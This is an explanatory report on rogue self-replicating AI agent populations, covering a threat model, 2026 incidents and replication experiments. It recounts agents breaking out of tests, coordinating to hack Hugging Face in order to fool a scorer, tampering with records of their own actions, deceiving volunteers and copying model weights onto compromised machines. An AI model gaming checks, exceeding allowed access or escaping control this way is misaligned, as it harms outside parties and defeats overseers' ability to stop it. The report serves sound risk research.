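# Self-replicating AI agents outside human control: whether rogue AI populations could survive, spread and be removed

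## What a rogue AI population is, and what it would need

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that no developer, owner or operator can direct or stop, and that keep up their numbers by copying themselves. Nobody has publicly documented one. The idea took its present form in 2023, when researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities asked whether an agent could earn money, get hold of computers and install itself on them without help. Governments took up a version of the worry in 2024. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and "rogue AI" became a common phrase in the news. Much of the public argument fails to separate the question of whether agents misbehave from the question of whether a population of them could survive, spread and resist removal.

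### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever has the file containing them can run the model. Some developers publish this file, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an interface (an API), so customers can send text and get text back but never hold the file. Running a trained model is called inference. For a large model, this requires graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, so a person, or an agent that can pay, can run a large model without owning hardware. Both the chips and rented time on them are usually called compute.

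An agent receives a goal and picks its own steps towards it, while a chatbot waits for someone to use it, as The Journal's *What is an AI 'agent', how can it 'go rogue'* explains. The difference lies mostly in the harness, the software around the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model replies with its next action, and the harness carries it out on a computer, adds the action and its result to the model's input, and prompts the model again. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher quoted in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, credits the combination of model, tools and memory with moving AI "from predicting text to performing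 actions".

An agent consists of the model weights and a much smaller bundle of code, instructions and stored memory. Which of the two parts it has to copy matters a good deal later in this report.

### Four events under one word

A rogue agent is an agent that no person or organization directs or can reliably stop, whatever its motives. In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly described loss of control as when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

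Many people take "rogue" to refer to an AI's intent, not to whether anyone can control it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the July agents had "not gone rogue", because OpenAI had set them a task and they cheated at it. They were not rogue on the control test either, because OpenAI could switch them off, and did.

News reports use "rogue" for very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four. One is breaking into a system, where an agent gains unauthorized access by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut estimates the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because defenders often find security holes as soon as attackers do. Another is breaking out, where an agent leaves the enclosed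 environment in which its developer is testing it. Both have already happened, and the Hugging Face attack involved both.

In a full escape, the agent would run on machines that its developer cannot reach. In an infiltration, agents would work without permission inside the developer's own systems, close to the model weights and a very large amount of compute. Safety researchers call this a rogue deployment, a term introduced in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. Sourbut classes both full escape and infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

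Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, might disagree about infiltration. He told a summit that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own compute to the July agents, as Hindustan Times reported. The chronology in ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* is less dramatic but supports part of his claim. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they turned back on OpenAI's infrastructure and carried on until 19 July, when the company's monitoring flagged them and it began shutting the runs down. Six days is a long time to go unnoticed, but OpenAI could end the takeover once it looked, whereas a lasting infiltration would have to survive being discovered.

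Of the four events, only full escape leads directly to a rogue population. Breaking in and breaking out are steps an agent might take toward one.

### Replication, and how it became a policy concern

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the question of whether a machine can replicate itself to John von Neumann in the late 1940s. The paper defines self-replication as an AI system creating, on its own, a running and separate copy of itself with the same functions, on a device it can access. Moving files does not count unless the copy starts up and responds to instructions. Installing a different model does not count either, because only a copy with the same functions can go on to copy itself again. The copy must also keep running if the original stops.

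Getting the device and paying for it are further problems, and Kinniment and colleagues had already folded them into a broader notion in December 2023. They worked at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they called it autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI system has this to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
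- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognize that a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights, in which case the agent would have nothing left to escape from, and whoever had the weights could train it further towards replication. ARA is therefore an ability rather than a situation like being rogue, and an agent could have the full ability without ever leaving a laboratory.

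They cared about this ability more than most because it makes every other risk harder to bound. A tester can estimate what one agent will do in an afternoon, but it is much harder to estimate what thousands or millions of copies could do over years, when they can spend their income on more copies, a better harness, or possibly training more capable successors.

The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a model to handle longer texts. They chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent that failed them could hardly manage ARA itself. Human overseers intercepted actions that might affect outsiders and overrode the models' refusals, because the team wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder tasks,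 a test of targeted deception on a consenting volunteer, the agent researched a different person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. That warning is more useful today than the scores, because the models they tested are now more than three years old.

Governments soon took up the phrase. On 22 May 2024, the second day of a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In paragraph 1.4, which "The World and Japan" Database (2024) reproduces, the ministers recognized that severe risks could come from models able or inclined to evade human oversight. One of their examples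 was "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

Because of those last words, an agent that replicates on its owner's instructions would count for Kinniment and colleagues but not for the ministers. The ministers also did not set a limit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records an agreement to develop shared thresholds, and paragraph 1.4 itself mentions the need for more empirical data.

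### Cases near the line

An AI assistant that its owner set up and forgot can keep running because its bills are still charged to a credit card. Nobody directs it, but it is unattended rather than rogue, because the owner, the bank or the hosting company could stop it in minutes.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that could pay their own way, offers a scale for classifying such cases. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and compute, and withdrawing them stops the agent. At level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or one account, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. At level 3, it can set up copies elsewhere and survive the loss of any single machine. At level 4, it can also revise its own strategies, tools and code. The forgotten assistant is at level 1. An agent becomes rogue somewhere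 between levels 2 and 3, depending on whether the host has any reason to check what the agent is doing.

Agents resembling the bottom of this scale have already contacted the public. In September 2026 a California radio station received a story pitch from "Driel", which admitted it was an AI agent a few days old. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) traced the agent to iLands, a platform on which agents do small jobs for tokens and go dormant when the tokens run out. In August Toby Ord, an AI researcher in Britain, had asked online whether other people were also getting emails from agents claiming that they might die soon without help. Faulty code seems to have caused the emails by misreporting the agents' balances. The agents were looking for paid work to keep running, which is part of the ARA list. But they depended entirely on a platform that somebody operates, so they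 were nowhere near rogue.

A worm that criminals direct belongs with ordinary crime, even though it copies itself and its victims can't easily stop it. It would become a rogue population if the criminals lost their means of control or went to prison while it kept spreading.

This boundary is less clear when agents make money for their developer. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax. The developer profits from the agents but may not be able to halt them. If nobody else can halt them either, and the developer no longer directs them, they are rogue, even though the developer still profits.

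Some agents act on the open internet while their weights stay on the developer's servers, as happened in July 2026. ITWeb compared those agents with self-sovereign ones and found that they had earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. They used machines they had no right to, all paid for by others. Because the model ran at OpenAI, stopping inference there stopped the agents. This method is not fully reliable, because a developer cannot stop an agent it has not noticed.

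The hardest case to classify is an agent that uses a rented model and copies only its instructions and memory. Pan and colleagues don't count this as self-replication, because the model server isn't copied, and if the provider shuts it down, both the original and the copy stop. For this reason they mostly tested open-weight models. Qu and colleagues do count it, provided that each new instance can run, earn money and reproduce by itself.

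Both have a point, and the disagreement is about how many providers there are. If only one company serves the model, that company is a choke point, because many agents depend on it and someone can cut off the supply. If dozens of firms serve the same open-weight model, an agent that loses one can move to another. It seems best to count agents that rely on outside providers as replicating and to record the dependence as a weakness.

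### The argument in six premises

The case for worrying about rogue populations depends on a chain of premises. If any of the first four is false, no lasting population appears. If the fifth is false, the population probably does not last long, and if the sixth is false, it is only a nuisance. The premises are probably not independent, since an agent skilled enough to earn its running costs is probably also skilled at avoiding removal. Multiplying their separate probabilities would then make the whole case look less likely than it is.

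1. Agents come to run uncontrolled. Escape is only one route. People could steal weights, or release an agent deliberately: Qu and colleagues imagine a launch for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and compare it with the early days of Bitcoin. Good security at the leading companies would not be enough to refute this premise, since open-weight models are already out of their makers' hands. A refutation would have to show that operators keep a working off switch over every capable agent, or that no one who could let one go would want to.

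2. They can copy themselves. Pan and colleagues report that 11 of the 32 systems they tested did so, some of them small enough for a personal computer. Those were test machines to which the agents had access. The premise would fail if copying broke down on the messier machines that agents could reach in practice, or if it worked only for models too weak to do anything that the later premises require.

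3. They can get hardware, and pay for it or steal it. For an agent that pays, Qu and colleagues state the condition as an inequality: expected revenue must at least equal the combined cost of inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. ITWeb maintains that every ingredient is already for sale and that the remaining gap is "procurement". The paper it relies on is more careful. Its authors see limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods, because small errors accumulate over long jobs. Being able to buy the parts of a business is a long way from running one at a profit. The premise falls if agents lose money on honest and dishonest work alike and if owners of hijacked machines find and evict them quickly. One of those failures without the other would leave a route open.

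4. Copies appear faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each agent makes working copies at a steady rate *s* and faces removal at a steady rate *r*. It then lasts 1/*r* on average and leaves *s*/*r* copies behind, which is its reproduction number. Above 1 the population tends to grow, and below 1 it dies out. An agent that makes a copy every ten days and lasts thirty leaves three. If defenders cut its life to eight days it leaves 0.8, and the line ends without anyone having to find every last copy. To refute this premise, then, one would need measurements of detection and copying under realistic conditions that keep the ratio below 1.

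5. The population adapts. Providers close accounts, defenders learn what the agents look like, and ways of earning money dry up. A fixed program would be caught out sooner or later. An agent could in principle watch its own results, try a change, test it and undo it if it fails, but Qu and colleagues note that such attempts often damage abilities that the agent already had. The evidence against adaptation would be agents that get worse as they revise themselves, or a single countermeasure that works against all the copies and keeps working.

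6. It becomes large or capable enough for catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is a very high bar. Kinniment and colleagues suggest two ways of getting near it. Copies might improve at something extremely dangerous, such as designing biological weapons, or a huge number of them might carry out ordinary crimes like blackmail and ransomware at a scale no human gang could match. Against this, compute that an agent spends on paying its rent and dodging removal is compute it cannot spend on anything else. A population that survives only by putting nearly all its effort into surviving would satisfy the first five premises and fail this one.

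## How AI agents come to run without anyone in charge

For the first premise to hold, at least one agent has to end up where nobody can direct or stop it. Someone could release it on purpose, a stranger could run a model whose weights are public, an owner could forget about an agent, a thief could steal the weights, or the agent could escape from the company that built it. Escape got nearly all the attention in 2026, but it requires the most capable agent, because in the other cases people do the difficult part.

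### Deliberate release and open weights

In April 2023 an anonymous person set up ChaosGPT, an agent built from OpenAI's models and a free harness called Auto-GPT, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about them on Twitter and got no further. It was never rogue, since its owner could close the program and OpenAI could cut off the model, but it showed that someone would try to make a destructive agent.

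Later projects, such as iLands, have tended instead to ask agents to earn the money they need to run. To become rogue, a released agent must also escape the control of whoever released it. This is difficult with a rented model because the provider can refuse service, but an agent using an open-weight model doesn't depend on a model provider.

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model without an outside company being able to block or see the work, though the hardware for the largest models is expensive. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

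Some models also misbehave even though nobody released them to do so. Hindustan Times reported that in December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model Alibaba built on its Qwen3 design, saw it try to mine cryptocurrency and open connections that could let an outside server past a firewall. Nobody had authorized either. Mining uses computing power to earn money, which an agent without an owner would need.

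Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone releasing a capable open-weight agent and then losing the ability to stop it. This is weak reassurance, because anyone who had done this would have little reason to announce it.

### Agents left running

A forgotten agent whose bills still get paid can also lose its owner's instructions. TechBriefly (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a director at Meta while she typed orders to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free platform for running agents. Like many harnesses, OpenClaw summarizes older conversation when the text gets too long for the model, and the summary had left out her safety instruction. An agent running unattended for months would go through many such summaries, and each one could drop an instruction.

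A company that is actively searching can miss a running model too. After the July attack, OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work on the family of internal models mainly responsible. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one more version kept running with little traffic for another six days, during a company-wide emergency, until staff shut it down on 29 July. That version was not rogue, since OpenAI could stop it as soon as someone found it.

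### Copying the files and renting the model

OpenClaw, originally named Clawdbot, became very popular in late January 2026. Its users gave their agents memory, accounts and permission to act at any hour. Moltbook, a social network where such agents posted and replied to one another, launched the same month. It was often hard to tell whether an agent had come up with a post itself or its owner had told it what to write.

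An OpenClaw agent usually runs on a rented model, so to replicate, it would have to copy only some free software and a handful of text files that hold its instructions, character and memories. Some AI safety writers worried about agents spreading this way and called them "personality self-replicators".

A personality self-replicator needs much less skill to copy itself than an agent that carries its own weights. The second kind of agent has to obtain the weights, move a file that can run to hundreds of gigabytes, find a machine with enough GPU memory and get the model working there. A personality self-replicator needs an ordinary computer, some free software, a little text and an account with a model provider. A fairly unskilled agent might manage this long before it could steal or install a model. The copy can also use the best models on the market, even though it could not obtain their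 weights.

A copy that runs on a provider's model depends on that provider for every step it takes. The provider can inspect the copy's requests and the account behind them, and can close the account. In early 2026 open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so a handful of companies supplied nearly every model good enough to keep such an agent going. Together, those companies could have stopped most of a population of these agents.

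This protection weakens as open-weight models improve, because an agent could fall back on a model running on its own machine. The two designs then start to converge, because an agent that can install a model will usually do better with one nobody can take away. The lighter design would probably survive only on machines too small or too cheap to run a model.

OpenClaw agents did not become a self-sustaining population, and people who had worried about one revised their views within weeks. One participant in the debate had thought that such agents could spiral out of control within weeks or months. That person later wrote that this was probably wrong because the agents were not autonomous enough yet, but thought they did not seem far from it. Another put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that humans start.

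### Stolen weights

The nearest precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the model's weights, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta had no way to take them back. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights for any of the leading companies' best models.

Reuters' reporting on OpenAI, summarized in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, makes an attempt to steal model weights look plausible. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with the company's executives and board, including overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. Much of the company's code sat in one shared store. OpenAI says the store does not contain the weights and that it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate,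 restricted systems. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting a recording device in a conference room for executives. The accusation does not involve weights, but it concerns the kind of insider a thief would want to recruit.

When an AI is stolen, the thief is in charge of it, so theft alone doesn't produce a rogue agent. But the developer can no longer shut the AI down, and whether anyone else can depends on how careful the thief is.

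### The attack on Hugging Face

The events that led to the July attack began on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that relied on files it could not reach. The company had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through Artifactory, an internal service from which agents fetch software, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

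Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts several chances OpenAI missed to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity took Artifactory down. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of it, OpenAI's staff took it offline, fixed the known vulnerabilities and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board. Some of them had been trained while the old one existed, so they may have learned that looking for one was useful.

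*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of what followed. Two of the three researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

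Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their methods, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the others useful information.

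The weights stayed at OpenAI throughout, and the agents made no working copies of themselves outside it. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and installed a small control program there, but the program contained no model and could only carry out commands. Every new agent, including those that joined on 10 and 11 July, came from a test run that OpenAI launched. By the measure in the previous section, the agents' reproduction number was therefore zero.

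The attack also partly ended by itself. By the morning of 12 July many runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to a timeline by Dubach, then fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own Artifactory. The alerts that day finally led OpenAI to stop the test. It deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 25 July it halted all training and inference on the model that had led the attack. A rogue population would leave similar material behind, and defenders who removed every agent but missed the keys would make it easy for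 later agents to regain access.

### The other breaches of 2026

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests, according to Hindustan Times. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort but failed, then read a user's personal information on someone else's system. Opus 4.7 had a fictional target but reached a real business with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped.

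Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. This comes closest to an AI agent spreading, but the package, like the control program at Hugging Face, was ordinary malicious code with no model inside. The models were running in Anthropic's own tests, so the company could end each episode by ending the test.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute lost control of an agent during its own tests. The agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a human volunteer to approve it. Its use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, set off the institute's alarm. Hindustan Times reported that the institute recorded 19 deceptive actions of this kind, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

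The evidence on Google and Meta is thinner. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit using Google's Gemini agents, and describes how Meta's assistant, Muse, read an employee's private Signal messages. Reuters reported the Meta case after seeing internal posts, and a company spokesman called such cases isolated. The Meta case is a privacy problem, far short of an agent that nobody can stop, and neither account mentions model weights leaving the companies or copies running elsewhere.

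OpenAI kept finding older cases. On 19 June, one of its agents, assigned to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the model set up ongoing access, which suggests that it left no copy of itself running there. But nearly eight weeks passed between the break-in and the first record of it.

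OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents going rogue in the autumn, in the first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it disclosed four others, two of which it rated critical and had taken months to discover (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of them public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent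 Attacks*.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed an incident that stayed inside the company. An internal model in training was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the harness compressed its context, the same step that caused trouble in the OpenClaw email case. The agent then looked for a script that the user had never mentioned and wrote new ones designed to send hidden copies of outgoing email to an outside address. In its reasoning, it called the recipient an "attacker", according to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*. It continued even after seeing its real task again, but it never ran the scripts and no email was sent. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behavior came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the text they read.

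### Lax testing or loss of control

Several security researchers think "rogue" is the wrong word for these incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the test environments was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face hack negligence. Both comments appear in the Associated Press article *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026).

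O'Neil (2026), in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, gives much the same explanation, that the agents had a goal and found they could reach it by breaking in. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, objects to the word "rogue" because it excuses the company. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if your dog bites someone, you cannot blame the dog for going rogue.

OpenAI's own report supports much of this. The company had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents. It had switched off safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and its staff let a test continue after an alarm.

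Misra's "exactly" is too strong, though. Nobody trained the agents to attack another company, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it as out of scope and unethical. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions to trick the scorer.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, argues that the cause makes little difference to what could happen next. An agent that bends rules to reach a goal might also find a way to run on outside hardware to reach it. Then "there's no one to turn you off," he told the Associated Press.

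Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* that a swarm with greater abilities and a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet.

Aguirre is right that an agent can end up beyond control without wanting freedom. But the July agents went only part of the way he describes, because they took control of outside machines but kept using a model that ran at OpenAI. They did not need to keep running after the test to get a good score, and some gave up their own runs to help the others. Amodei's forecast assumes a persistence that the July agents did not have.

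If lax testing was the cause, better security should make escapes rarer. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

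## Experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves

The second premise, that agents can copy themselves, involves both capability, which is whether an agent can make a working copy of itself when told to, and propensity, which is whether it tries to do so unasked. A model may follow an instruction to replicate but never try on its own, or it may try often but lack the skill to get a copy running.

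Some capability tests measure component skills one at a time, such as buying a server or moving a large file. Others require the agent to complete the whole process, so one failed step ruins the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time.

### From component skills to a working copy

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, had copied themselves without help. Reading notes on their paper, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, give success rates of 50% for the Llama model and 90% for the Qwen model. Journalists described this as crossing a critical threshold, as in eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025).

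Pan and colleagues extended their study in March 2025 to the 32 systems mentioned earlier, giving each ten trials, and 11 of the systems succeeded. The agent had to log in to a container (a lightweight virtual machine) with only basic software, transfer its code and weights there, install whatever was missing, and start both the model and the agent program.

Bigger models succeeded more often, from 10% of the time for a model with 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, to 70% for one with 123 billion. No model below a certain score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. The agents also improvised around obstacles, for example by shutting down other programs that conflicted with the copy.

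OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on skills related to replication and found that they managed only a few, even though these models ranked well above those the Fudan group tested on public scoreboards. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check the results. That complaint is fair, but the Fudan agents also had an easier task, because they started with a machine they could already reach. This probably explains as much of the difference in results as the harnesses do.

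The UK AI Security Institute tested the component skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining resources and model weights, replicating onto new compute and staying there. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

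This steep rise over two and a half years is in scores on separate tasks, which the institute did not require an agent to complete in sequence. The strongest models did best at getting money and compute, but struggled to replicate onto the compute and keep access to it. The institute judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The Fudan agents often completed the stage that the institute's agents struggled with, even though several of the institute's models were far stronger. The two groups evidently gave similar names to tasks of different difficulty.

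In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and the RepliBench paper as weak evidence against it. Under their rules, this conflict makes the overall evidence "Speculative", their lowest grade. Three of them independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would carry over to real conditions.

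The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely agents are to have the ability. It also makes the two studies look more opposed than they are, since an agent could easily be able to install itself on a prepared machine but fail harder versions of the surrounding tasks. The review appeared in October 2026 but includes only studies collected up to August 2025, before anyone had published an experiment that combined breaking into a machine with copying onto it.

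### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed an agent and a target machine on an isolated network. A single prompt told the agent to break into the target and install a complete working copy of a model and its harness there, and nobody intervened after that. The team ran more than 1,000 trials, varying the wording of the prompt, the security flaw in the target and the software set-up.

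The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in, from finding the target's web application to gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model there and receiving an answer from it. A run counted as a success if it reached the last milestone.

The researchers built the targets themselves and made them easy to compromise. Each ran a web application with no defenses and one planted, low-difficulty flaw of a common type. Exploiting the flaw would expose the login details for the underlying machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in real applications. Every target also had the GPUs and disk space that the copy would need.

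The table gives the results for the first target, based on the counts that Air and colleagues published. Their headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column gives rates that include those runs.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
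| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
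| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse, and in these tests a change of wording was sometimes enough. But refusals would slow the growth of an actual population, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies.

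The closed models, Claude and GPT, copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because their own weights stay on company servers. The researchers put Qwen's files on the starting machine for them to copy. This is not self-replication by the Fudan definition, because the copy is a different model from the one that made it. The 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into an easy machine and install another company's model on it. Qwen would have to make any further copies, at its much lower success rate. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up, and the figure is useful for that.

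The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from the copying stage. All three Claude models gained full control of the target in nearly every run where they cooperated. Opus 4 then transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but got only 6 copies to answer, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 and got 29 copies to answer. The models became much better at system administration, but the targets were too easy to show whether they had also become better at hacking.

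Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, and Air and colleagues describe the small open model as matching the closed one. The comparison is only approximate because the conditions differed. GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to move about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own, smaller file and passed the copying to a second agent that started with a clear memory. The samples are also small, and 12 successes in 36 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 50%.

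### Copies that make copies

Replication stops if a copy runs but cannot make another. To test whether copies could replicate, the team saved the target machine's state as the agent had left it, started the copy from that state and directed it to attack a second machine with a different flaw. They then repeated the process with a third machine. Qwen3.5-122B's copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

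These figures again leave out refusals. At the third step, the model declined in 327 of 421 runs (78%). With refusals included, the success rate at that step was 1.4%, or six working copies. Refusals did not rise steadily from one generation to the next, since the model declined in 62% of runs at the first step and in none at the second.

One experiment used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied over its weights, its harness and the prompt, and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

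The researchers had rented all four machines, made sure each had a suitable GPU, planted the flaws, and made the next target always appear under the same name. One completed chain shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If each jump worked at the 33% rate this model managed on the first target, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

In a later paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), other researchers reported that a worm driven by a model running on a single GPU spread through an isolated test network.

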